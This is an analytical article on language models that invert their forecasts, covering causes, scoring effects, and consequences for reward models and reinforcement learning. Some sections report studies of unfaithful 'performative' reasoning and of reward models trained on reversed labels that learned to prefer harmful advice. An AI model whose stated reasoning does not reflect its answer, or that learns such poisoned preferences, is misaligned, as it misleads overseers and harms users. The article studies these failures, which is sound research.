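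Sentence structure also affects how often models mix up two subjects. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave models sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." and had them complete a statement about what one person prepares or consumes. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, regularly got it wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most reliable. In an easier version, where each fact had its own sentence, most models were almost perfect. Forecasters usually write "A has a 25% chance and B has 50%", which is closer to the easier version, so a recent model should rarely confuse two teams in this way.

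A model can give a wrong binding while its activations still contain information about the right one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) wrote prompts that paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens (words or pieces of words) and asked for the action that went with one noun. When a model answered wrongly, they looked for the correct action in its activations using a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from them. In the median model, the probe found the correct action in 29% of the errors, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight actions. When they pushed the activations toward the probe's answer, accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by an average of 17 percentage points.

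So some of these errors happen because the model holds the right information but doesn't use it. In most of the median model's errors, though, the probe didn't find the correct action either. The models were also small, and the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, made so few mistakes (about 2%) that there were almost none to probe.

Agents make similar mistakes when names are ambiguous. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested agents on 60 tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when the agent knows several people by that name. The agents never picked the wrong tool, but those that acted without first checking whom or what the request meant picked the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. The tasks were designed to be confusing, so the rate should be lower in ordinary work.

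Forecasting questions can be just as easy to confuse, since they often come in sets where only the threshold differs. In an invented example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Swapping the numbers would make them consistent, but so would lowering the second to 40%. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the forecaster mixed up the two questions or judged one of them badly.

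### Confidence in the wrong thing

A model may also reason correctly and then report its confidence in its own answer where the prompt wanted the probability of Yes.

In one prompt from *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), the model has to score its confidence in its answer to a yes-or-no question from 1 to 5. In the puzzle that follows, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and it isn't in the white or the black one. If the question is whether the stamp is in the yellow case, the score should be 5. It should also be 5 if the question is about the white case, because the answer is certainly No. If the score measured the probability of Yes instead, it would have to be 1 for the white case.

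Kumaran makes it clearer what the confidence refers to by asking for it in a separate request. The request gives the model the question and its earlier answer, and the model rates that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". If the model answered "No" to a yes-or-no question with very high confidence, it should choose "Almost certain", which Kumaran's method converts to 95%. If someone later copied that number into a table of event probabilities, the table would show a 95% chance of the event instead of 5%.

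Training could make the mistake more likely. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasting models that give a short answer and the probability that it is correct. A model trained on thousands of questions in this format might still give the probability that its answer is correct when a prompt asks for the probability of Yes. This is a guess, and there appears to be no experiment that counts how often models confuse the two.

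The confusion should be easy to recognize in a large set of forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, a model that makes this mistake reports the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. A forecast of 10% becomes 90%, but a forecast of 90% doesn't change, so every inversion raises the number. With more than two outcomes, the confusion can instead cause a referent inversion, in which the model reports its confidence in B when asked about A.

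### An answer that comes before the reasoning

An answer can also contradict the reasoning if the reasoning never determined it. Sarfati and colleagues tested how much of a forecast exists before the reasoning begins. They gave open-ended questions about the news to Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained for forecasting. They let it reason as usual in one condition and inserted an empty reasoning section in the other, forcing it to answer immediately.

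The model's immediate answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two sets of Al Jazeera questions. Its stated confidence changed even less. On the main test, confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

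Probes gave similar results for the 8B version of the model. Sarfati and colleagues trained them to predict whether the final answer would prove correct. Given one correct and one incorrect forecast, a probe that read the activations before any reasoning identified the correct one about 76% of the time (chance is 50%). A probe that read them late in the reasoning did no better, and neither did the model's stated confidence. But the late probe was better calibrated. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the stated confidence, mostly because the model was overconfident. When the model stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, which is miscalibration rather than a sign of inversion.

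The same study shows that a forecast can change when the reasoning doesn't. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the 8B model's prompts. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than 5 points, and in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of these 107.

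In one respect, this is the best evidence for any of the six causes, because it concerns probabilities that a model stated about future events. But it isn't evidence of inversions. In about two thirds of questions, reasoning made the leading candidate *more* probable, so it mostly reinforced the early answer. Keeping an early answer despite contrary reasoning would also produce an unusual kind of error. Suppose a model settles on 70% for A, writes an analysis that supports 25%, and records 70% anyway. The number contradicts the reasoning, but it is neither B's chance of winning nor the chance that A doesn't win. It would match the exact complement, 75%, only by coincidence. On open-ended questions, the result would look more like a referent inversion, because the analysis would favor one candidate and the answer would name another.

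Studies of other tasks also find that models settle early. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* followed nine models through seven reasoning benchmarks and checked at each step whether the correct answer had appeared in the activations and in the text. The two matched at only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the roughly 168,000 mismatches, the most common type, deliberation continued in the text after the internal answer had settled. Another 15.5% were "contradictory states", in which the activations and the text differed strongly on whether the answer had appeared yet. That is a difference in timing, so the 15.5% is not a count of inversions.

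Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often switch from changing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. For easy recall questions, they could read the models' answers from their activations very early, but on difficult science questions the models showed signs of genuine reasoning. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. An early answer is therefore less likely to explain an inversion that follows a long and difficult derivation.

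Training may make a model's answer more likely to contradict its reasoning, since rewarding only the final answer doesn't require the reasoning to agree with it. Han, Lee and Do (2026) found in *RFEval* that adding current forms of reinforcement learning after supervised training can make reasoning less faithful, even when accuracy doesn't fall.

### A pull toward the usual answer

A model may also give a familiar answer when its own steps lead to an unfamiliar one. Evidence for this comes from *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024), which tested GPT-4 and two other models of that time on a simple cipher. The cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of three, CAT becomes FDW. The models had to decode a word letter by letter and then write it out.

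The decoding steps are the same whether the result is a common word such as "mariner" or nonsense such as "xcbrouw", but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 70% when the correct output was probable to 26% when it was improbable. The drop could come from errors in decoding individual letters, or from the last step, where the model might write a familiar word despite having decoded an odd string correctly. Only the second kind of error resembles an inversion, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish the two.

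More recent models have similar tendencies. Yoon and colleagues found that a model often favors one answer to negated questions, and that it more often fails to change its answer when the original answer was the one it favors.

In forecasting, the familiar answer might be a low probability, because so many questions ask whether something dramatic will happen. A model that reasons to 90% for "Will the ceasefire hold?" could then write 10%, a polarity inversion. It could also give the favorite's high probability when the question is about the underdog, a referent inversion. Nobody seems to have tested either case. The pull toward a familiar answer might also move a forecast only partway, say from 90% to 70%, which would be an ordinary bias.

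### Information that doesn't reach a yes-or-no answer

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models 80 yes-or-no questions whose stated facts contradict common sense, for example in a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the answer supported by those facts at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The models' own answers, taken from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. Larger models did no better. But the question's format made a great difference. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26% on the ordinary question and 99% when choosing between options A and B, which stated the two possible directions of cause and effect.

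If a forecasting model had the same fault, it would work out that an event is likely and still answer as if it were unlikely, which is a polarity inversion. But there are a few problems with applying the result to forecasts. The correct answer was Yes for 47.5% of the questions, so a model that always said No would score 52.5%, the top of the observed range, and some of the failures may come from a preference for the word "No". Ding and Zhang also acknowledge that the probe's labels were partly confounded with question format. In a more tightly controlled set of items, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B was always right, but so were the model's own answers. That supports the claim that the information is present, but it leaves no gap between the probe and the answers to explain.

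The models in the main test also answered immediately, whereas in an inverted forecast the model has already written the right conclusion and only the final number is wrong. Letting Qwen2.5-7B reason first reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A useful check would be whether the remaining errors followed correct reasoning, because any that did would be much closer to inversions.

### Telling the causes apart

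The causes should leave different patterns in a large collection of inverted forecasts.

| Cause | Inversions it predicts | Pattern to look for | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | polarity | errors on negatively worded questions, in both directions | named answers to negated questions |
| Entity binding | referent, or polarity if the text has a number for both Yes and No | the number belongs to a neighbor in the list or a similar name | recall of paired words, agents' choice of target |
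| Confusion about confidence | both | on yes-or-no questions, only numbers below 50% flip | prompts that ask for confidence, with no count of errors |
| Early answer | referent on open-ended questions, otherwise contradictions of any size | the number matches the one given without reasoning | stated confidence in real forecasts |
| Pull toward the usual answer | both | the number moves toward the common answer | decoding of ciphers |
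| Information that doesn't reach the answer | polarity | the error disappears with options A and B | next-word Yes or No |

Even ten inverted forecasts could help identify the cause. Suppose that 65% of a model's forecasts are below 50%. A cause that inverts forecasts regardless of their size would raise the number in about 65% of cases, so the chance that all ten inversions were upward would be 0.65¹⁰, or a little over 1%. Ten upward inversions would therefore suggest confusion about confidence, unless some other feature of the questions made low forecasts easier to invert.

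## What does an inversion do to a score, a ranking or a reward?

An inverted forecast lowers a score most when the model was most confident. Inversions in 1% of forecasts can reorder a close leaderboard. They do less harm when training a reward model, provided they occur at random. If they all occur on one kind of question, a model trained on them learns the wrong preference for that kind of question.

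### The cost of one inverted forecast

Suppose an event has probability *p* and a model reports *r*. The expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². Even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), because the outcome is uncertain. The second term is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability, and equals the square of the error.

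In a polarity inversion, the model reports 1 − *p* instead of *p*, which adds (2*p* − 1)² to the expected score. In the football match where A has a 25% chance of winning, reporting 75% adds 0.25. A referent inversion, where the model reports B's 50% chance as A's, adds 0.0625.

The effect of an inversion on the Brier score depends on the outcome *y*, which is 1 or 0. Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* changes the score by (1 − *p* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)², which factors into (1 − 2*p*)(1 − 2*y*). When *p* is 90%, the inversion worsens the score by 0.8 if the event happens and improves it by 0.8 if it doesn't. If the event happens nine times in ten, the score worsens by 0.64 on average, from 0.09 to 0.73. That is almost three times the 0.25 that the evaluation in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* assigns to a missing forecast, which is also the score for a guess of 50%.

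*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the logarithmic score as well as the Brier score. In the version where lower is better, the logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the forecaster meant to give an event probability *p*, an inversion gives it 1 − *p* instead. This adds ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) to the score when the event happens and subtracts the same amount when it doesn't. If *p* is the event's true probability, the inversion raises the score by (2*p* − 1) ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) on average. At 90% this is 0.8 × 2.20, or about 1.76 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

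| Sound forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected Brier score if inverted | Brier cost | Log-score cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 1.76 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 4.50 |

An inversion can worsen a forecast's Brier score by at most 1, while it can worsen the log score without limit. But a sound forecast of 99% has a very low expected score on both measures, so inverting one in a hundred such forecasts nearly doubles the expected average on either measure.

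All of these figures hold only if the model's intended probability was right. An inversion worsens a good forecaster's score more than a poor one's. If the intended probability was 90% and the true probability was 70%, the inversion raises the Brier score by an average of 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32, which is half the increase if 90% had been right.

### How a 1% rate can change a ranking

If a model's forecasts are all at 90% or 10% and it inverts 1% of them, its average Brier score worsens by 0.0064. On the 1,430 BTF-3 questions that all nine agents answered, the agents ranked second to fifth were within 0.004 of each other, and FutureSearch couldn't separate them statistically. A 1% inversion rate in the second-ranked agent alone could have moved it to fifth.

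Real forecasts are often closer to 50%, where an inversion adds less to the Brier score. We can estimate the average increase from the Brier score itself. A well-calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score, *B*, is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). An inversion adds an expected (2*p* − 1)², which equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), so the average increase is 1 − 4*B*. On FutureSearch's current leaderboard, the agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.130 on yes-or-no questions. If it is well calibrated, an inversion would add an average of about 0.48 to its score on the affected question, and a 1% inversion rate would add about 0.005 to its overall score, still more than the 0.004 range. For Claude Opus 5, which scores 0.116, each inversion would add about 0.54. A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, which inversions don't change.

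FutureSearch calls a lasting edge of 0.01 a substantial gap between forecasting systems. By the same estimate, an inversion rate of about 2% would produce a gap that large, while the copying slips' rate of about 0.2% would produce a gap of only 0.001.

Luck matters too, since a 1% rate means only about 14 inversions in 1,430 forecasts. Some agents will have more and some fewer, and an inversion will occasionally improve a score because the unlikely outcome happened. If all the forecasts are at 90% or 10%, inversions will usually worsen an agent's score by a total of 0.002 to 0.011. Two agents with the same skill and inversion rate could therefore end up several places apart in a ranking.

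Liptay and colleagues report that their earlier benchmark, BTF-2, can detect differences of 0.004. A large enough benchmark could therefore show that an agent with inversions is worse than other agents. But a developer who saw only the score might well spend months improving the agent's research when the fault was in the last line of its answers.

An error in the answer key has the same effect on an agent's score as an inversion, because scoring 1 − *p* against the right outcome gives the same result as scoring *p* against the wrong one. Such errors are a problem for benchmarks, and Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions that an AI search tool resolved automatically. An inversion affects only the agent that made it, whereas a wrong outcome affects every agent that answered the question and so mostly preserves their order, although it penalizes the confident ones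 more.

### Inversions that look like overconfidence

Suppose a well-calibrated model intends to say 90% as often as it intends to say 10%, and inverts a fraction *e* of its forecasts. Of the forecasts recorded as 90%, a fraction 1 − *e* are as intended, and those events happen 90% of the time. The rest are inverted 10% forecasts, whose events happen 10% of the time. More generally, if the model intends to say *q* as often as 1 − *q*, events with a recorded probability of *q* happen with frequency (1 − *e*)*q* + *e*(1 − *q*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*q*.

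With *e* at 5%, events recorded at 90% happen 86% of the time, and events recorded at 10% happen 14% of the time. On a calibration chart, this looks the same as mild overconfidence. The usual remedy is recalibration, which adjusts all of a model's forecasts by one formula fitted to past results. Here it would change every 90% to 86% and every 10% to 14%. That makes the sound forecasts slightly worse and barely corrects the inverted ones, since a forecast that should be 90% but was recorded as 10% only moves to 14%.

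Inversions worsen the average score by *e*(2*q* − 1)². Recalibration moves each forecast by *e*(2*q* − 1) and improves the average score by the square of that distance, *e*²(2*q* − 1)², so it recovers a fraction *e* of the damage. If a model inverts 5% of its forecasts, recalibration recovers 5% of the damage. Finding the inverted forecasts and correcting only those would recover all of it.

A large gain from recalibration is therefore also poor evidence of inversions. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* reports that Platt scaling, a common recalibration method that fits a curve to the forecasts' log-odds, improved the Brier scores of bots on Metaculus by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. For inversions alone to produce that gain in this model, *e*² would have to be at least 0.016. The bots would then have to invert more than one forecast in eight, and ordinary miscalibration is a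 far better explanation than that.

Inversions show up more clearly in a calibration chart when most forecasts fall on the same side of 50%. Suppose a model intends 10% for four fifths of its questions and 90% for the rest, and inverts 5% of each group. Events recorded at 10% then happen 11% of the time, which is close to the forecast, but events recorded at 90% happen only 76% of the time. This is because most of the inverted forecasts were meant to be 10%, and they are recorded among the much smaller number of 90% forecasts. This pattern is a reason to read some of the high forecasts before recalibrating, although a model that overestimates the events it considers likely could produce the same chart.

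Some systems recalibrate by pushing forecasts away from 50%. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that language models hedge toward 50%, for example by giving 60% where 85% would be right. Their system therefore multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by √3. This improved the Brier score on one set of questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076, but Alur and colleagues note that it moves forecasts on the wrong side of 50% further from the correct answer.

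In their example, the correction raises a 60% forecast to 67%, which improves the expected Brier score from 0.19 to 0.16. If the model had inverted its 60% to 40%, the same correction would lower it to 33% and worsen the expected score from 0.33 to 0.40. The correction worsens the score of an inverted forecast by a little over twice as much as it improves the score of a sound one, so it still improves the average score if fewer than about 30% of the forecasts are inverted. Any inversions in the data used to fit the correction will make it weaker than it should be for sound forecasts.

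A simpler precaution is to cap forecasts, for instance at 2% and 98%. Paleka and colleagues work out the best cap for the log score when a fraction *η* of the outcomes in the answer key are wrong and the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Wrong outcomes and inverted forecasts affect the score in the same way, so their result applies here too. The best lower limit is 2*η*/(1 + 2*η*), or about 2% when *η* is 1%. Errors at that rate worsen the log score by an average of 0.01 nats per forecast, and the cap recovers only 0.0002 nats of that. It would recover more on questions where most forecasts are close to 0 or 1, because the penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecast approaches either extreme.

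### Averaging several forecasts

Many systems ask a model the same question several times and combine the answers. Suppose the sound forecast is 90% and one of five samples is inverted, so the samples are 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% and 10%. Using one sample at random would add an average of 0.128 to the expected Brier score. Using the mean, 74%, would add 0.16², or about 0.026, which is a fifth as much, and using the median, 90%, would add nothing.

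The median fails only when at least three of the five samples are inverted. If each has an independent 1% chance of being inverted, that happens about once in 100,000 questions. But the samples may not be independent, because the question itself can cause the error. If the model overlooks the "fail to" in "Will A fail to win?", it may overlook it in most of the samples, and then no way of combining them will correct the error. With three inverted, the median is 10% and the mean is 42%, so the median is much worse.

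In practice, the method of combining forecasts seems to matter little. On one set of questions, Alur and colleagues found Brier scores of 0.1140 for the mean of ten forecasts, 0.1138 for the median and 0.1142 for a mean that drops the highest and lowest, compared with 0.1182 for a single forecast. These similar scores don't rule out inversions, since a 1% inversion rate would raise the Brier score of the mean of ten forecasts by only about 0.0007, even if every sound forecast were at 90%.

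However, the median discards information when samples disagree for good reasons. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, ran five trials per question and compared the median with a mean of the log-odds. On prediction-market questions, the median was worse by the equivalent of about 0.003 on the Brier scale. In the example above, the mean of the log-odds gives 79%, which worsens the Brier score by 0.012. If inversions are independent and the sound forecasts are at 90%, about 4% of samples would have to be inverted before the median's benefit outweighed its loss. A developer who suspects a rate that high would do better to fix the inversions.

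When Alur and colleagues had another model read ten forecasts with their reasoning and write a final one, it scored 0.1168, worse than the simple mean. They found that the model gave too much weight to outliers, and an inverted forecast is usually an outlier. A version that could run new searches to settle disagreements scored 0.1125, better than the mean.

### Flipped labels in a reward model

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use those scores to train the language model. The reward model usually learns from pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. If an LLM judge supplies the labels, every time it writes that B is better but prints [A], it adds a flipped label to the reward model's training data.

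The standard method, called the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards. If people (or a perfectly reliable judge) prefer the better answer at a rate *s*, the reward gap is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). Suppose a fraction *e* of the labels are flipped at random. The better answer is recorded as the winner when it was preferred and the label is correct, or when it wasn't preferred and the label is flipped. Its recorded win rate is therefore (1 − *e*)*s* + *e*(1 − *s*), which simplifies to *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*s*, the same formula as in the calibration chart.

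With *s* at 0.9 and *e* at 0.1, the recorded rate is 0.82, and the fitted reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52. The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly, but it underestimates how much better one is. Larger gaps shrink more. If the true rate is 0.99, the gap falls from 4.60 to 2.11. Even when everyone agrees on a pair, the gap can't exceed ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. An answer that is dangerously wrong may therefore get a reward only a little lower than one that is merely worse than the alternative.

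As long as the flip rate *e* is below one half, the recorded rate stays on the correct side of 50%, so enough data will still give the correct ranking. But flips move the recorded rate closer to 50%, so it takes more comparisons to tell which answer is better. For closely matched answers, the number needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)², which is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 6 at 30%.

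Experiments agree with this fairly well. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on them. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Their confidence moved toward 50%, as the formula predicts. This improved calibration on one dataset because the models had been overconfident.

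Those results measure only whether the reward model ranks pairs correctly. Flipped labels can have a larger effect on a language model trained on them. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. They flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of about 20,000 labels at random and compared each resulting model with one trained on the original labels, using a reward model to judge which gave the better answers. The models trained on flipped labels won 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5% of the time, where 50% would mean they were just as good. Even 10% noise made the answers measurably worse, although the model was small, at 1.5 billion parameters, and noise might affect it more than a large one.

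If the flip rate is known, a correction can remove its average effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one for DPO. The corrected loss is 1 − *ε* times the loss for the recorded label, minus *ε* times the loss for the opposite label, all divided by 1 − 2*ε*, where *ε* is the flip rate. Averaged over sound and flipped labels, the terms for the wrong label cancel, leaving exactly the loss on clean data. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, this correction raised the win rates only to 49.4%, 46.6% and 40.0%, even though they supplied it with the true flip rate. The correction still trains on every flipped label, and someone running an LLM judge is unlikely to know its flip rate that precisely.

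A developer could instead try to find the flipped labels and correct them. An early attempt, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), reversed the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength, and the retrained reward model improved. But Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely beforehand to be sound or flipped, even someone who knows the true reward gap *d* will misclassify it with a probability of at least 1/(1 + *eᵈ*). For a gap of 2.20, the minimum is one in ten, because people who report their preferences honestly also choose the less popular answer that often.

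Luo and colleagues' own method reduces the weight of labels that the model being trained strongly disagrees with. Its win rate was 52.8% with no flips added and stayed between 53% and 55% at all three flip rates, so part of the gain has nothing to do with the flips. The method reduced the weight of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the sound ones. It doesn't use an LLM judge's rationale, which should be much better evidence than the label when the verdict is inverted.

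### Flips on one kind of question

Flips concentrated in one type of question are worse than random flips. Suppose a judge reads "Which answer is less harmful?" as "Which answer is more harmful?", and such questions make up 10% of the data. The overall flip rate is still 10%, but the reward gap stays at 2.20 for the other 90% of questions and becomes −2.20 for these. On these questions, the reward model has learned to prefer the more harmful answer, and more data of the same kind will only reinforce that preference. Overall accuracy could easily fail to reveal the problem, because it would fall by at most about 10 percentage points.

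*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues for treating the chance of a flip as a property of each pair for a similar reason. Luo and colleagues simulated both random flips and flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the true direction of preference and the one the model learned, where zero is perfect. For DPO, the angle was 0.38 radians with random flips and 0.59 with feature-dependent flips. Correcting for the overall flip rate changed neither figure by more than 0.001, because that correction undoes the shrinking of the reward gaps but doesn't identify which questions have the wrong labels. Luo and colleagues' own method reduced the second angle only to 0.57.

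A wrong preference learned on one subject can also spread to others. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained two strong reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, medicine or finance, with the harmful advice always labeled as better. Before this, the model based on Llama 3.1 8B never preferred the harmful answer in a test set of 799 pairs. Afterwards, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from seven other fields if it had trained on medicine, and in 97% if it had trained on finance. As a control, they trained the same model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favored the more polite one. It then preferred harmful answers in only about 10% of the test pairs.

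The problem was hard to detect with a standard benchmark. Scores on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after the medical training and to 79.0 after the financial training, and both models still scored higher than the other reward model in its original state. The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On these, the two versions preferred harmful answers 17% and 37% of the time.

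This experiment is far more extreme than anything an unreliable judge is likely to cause. All 1,000 labels were reversed, and the additional training included no correct ones to counteract them, so the result doesn't show that a dataset with 1% of its labels reversed would be affected in the same way. However, it shows that 1,000 reversed labels can be enough to cause this effect when a developer adapts an existing reward model to a narrow field, where one badly worded judging prompt could reverse most of the labels.

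### Rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each answer it produces and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned more. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies what happens when the reward comes from an unreliable checker that marks answers right or wrong. The result depends on a single number, *J*, the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. The checker's errors mostly slow learning when *J* is positive, but when *J* is negative, wrong answers multiply until they dominate. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors, the boundary was at zero, as the theory predicts.

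If a judge's only fault is that it reverses a fraction *e* of its verdicts, the two rates are 1 − *e* and *e*, so *J* is 1 − 2*e*. In code review, an estimated 2% to 5% of verdicts are contradictory. With *e* in that range, *J* would be between 0.90 and 0.96, and training would take slightly longer. But the theory applies to each prompt separately. If the judge reverses most of its verdicts on one type of task, *J* is negative for those tasks, and the model gets steadily worse at them while it improves at everything else.

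Forecasting models can learn from outcomes without a judge. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, the reward for a forecast is minus its Brier score. If a model reasons its way to 90% but records 10%, and the event happens, it receives −0.81 instead of the −0.01 it would have received for 90%. But if its reasoning is well calibrated, the event doesn't happen one time in ten, and the inverted forecast gets the better reward. For a forecast of 60% recorded as 40%, this happens four times in ten. Over many questions the reward discourages inversions, but the signal is noisy, and it is weakest for forecasts near 50%.

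Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the algorithms in the study, has the model answer each question four times and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose three answers give 90% and the fourth is inverted to 10%. If the event happens, the average reward is −0.21, so the sound answers are 0.20 above it and the inverted one is 0.60 below. If the event doesn't happen, the sound answers are 0.20 below the average and the inverted one is 0.60 above, so the training strongly encourages the inversion.

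The algorithm applies the same adjustment to every word in an answer, so the sound analysis in the inverted answer gets the same −0.60 as the wrong number at the end. If the other three answers contain the same analysis, their three adjustments of +0.20 cancel this out, and only the number is affected. But if only the inverted answer included an important piece of evidence, training will usually make the model less likely to look for it.

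Standard GRPO also divides each adjustment by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this example, the adjustments become +0.58 and −1.73 when the event happens. They would be the same if the model had inverted 60% to 40%, although that mistake worsens the Brier score far less. Without the division, the average penalty for an inversion is 16 times as large at 90% as at 60%, in proportion to the effect on the Brier score. With the division, it is only 4 times as large. The modified method that made the study's forecasts less extreme leaves out this division. Leaving it out should also direct more of the training toward the inversions that worsen the score most.

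A model that can't stop inverting can also improve its reward by hedging. If it inverts 5% of its forecasts, it should aim for 86% when it believes the probability is 90%, which is the same number that recalibration would give. The incentive is weak, since the gain is only 0.0016 per forecast. Still, some of the caution such a model learns could be a response to its own recording errors rather than to uncertainty about the world.

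In the best-known reversal of a reward, a coding mistake at OpenAI flipped the reward's sign in a training run, reversing every preference (Ziegler et al., 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the model close to ordinary language. The model therefore kept writing fluently while training pushed it toward the lowest possible ratings. Human raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt the production line.

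## Which checks on related questions reveal an inversion?

Related questions let us test a forecaster before anyone knows the outcome. In the simplest test, the negation check, the model gives the probabilities of an event and its complement in response to separate requests, and the two should sum to one. This catches most inversions of confident forecasts when the model inverts only one of the two answers, but it misses them when the model inverts both, because the answers still sum to one. Pairs also fail the check for many other reasons, so a failure alone is weak evidence of an inversion.

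### What the negation check detects

Suppose a model's reasoning supports a probability of *p* for an event and 1 − *p* for its complement. If the model inverts one of the two answers, it reports *p* twice or 1 − *p* twice, and the sum of the answers differs from 1 by |2*p* − 1|. If *p* is 0.9, the model reports 0.9 twice or 0.1 twice, and the sum is off by 0.8. If *p* is 0.55, the sum is off by only 0.1, which could easily be ordinary variation between runs.

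A single inversion therefore leaves two nearly equal answers on the same side of 50%. The share of pairs with both answers on the same side, called the same-side rate, is a more specific sign of inversions than the sum of the answers. If a model gives 70% to an event and 10% to its complement, the sum is 20 points short of 100%, but the answers are on opposite sides of 50%, so inverting one of two sound answers can't have produced them.

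If a model inverts 1% of its answers at random, about 2% of pairs will contain one inversion and only one pair in 10,000 will contain two. But a shared cause can invert both answers much more often. For example, a prompt in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* confuses Yes with No. A model that followed it literally would invert its answers to both a question and its negation. The two would still sum to one, so the paper's negation check couldn't have revealed the mistake.

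The complement check is much better at catching a model that reports its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of Yes. If the event has a 10% chance, the model answers "No" for the event and "Yes" for the complement, each with 90% confidence, so it reports 90% for both questions.

Even then, the check doesn't show which answer is wrong. Two answers of 90% could mean that the event is likely and the model inverted its answer about the complement, or that the event is unlikely and the model inverted its answer about the event.

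### Turning an inconsistency into a profit

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* reports an early test of this kind, using 175 pairs of complementary forecasting questions. The two probabilities in a pair should sum to 100%, but the sum was off by more than 20 percentage points for 52.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's pairs and 10.9% of GPT-4's. The researchers also asked several paraphrases of other questions, and the largest gap between any two answers exceeded 20 points for 30.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's questions and 12.5% of GPT-4's. GPT-3.5-turbo therefore seems to have had more trouble with complements than with rewording, while GPT-4 had about as much trouble with each.

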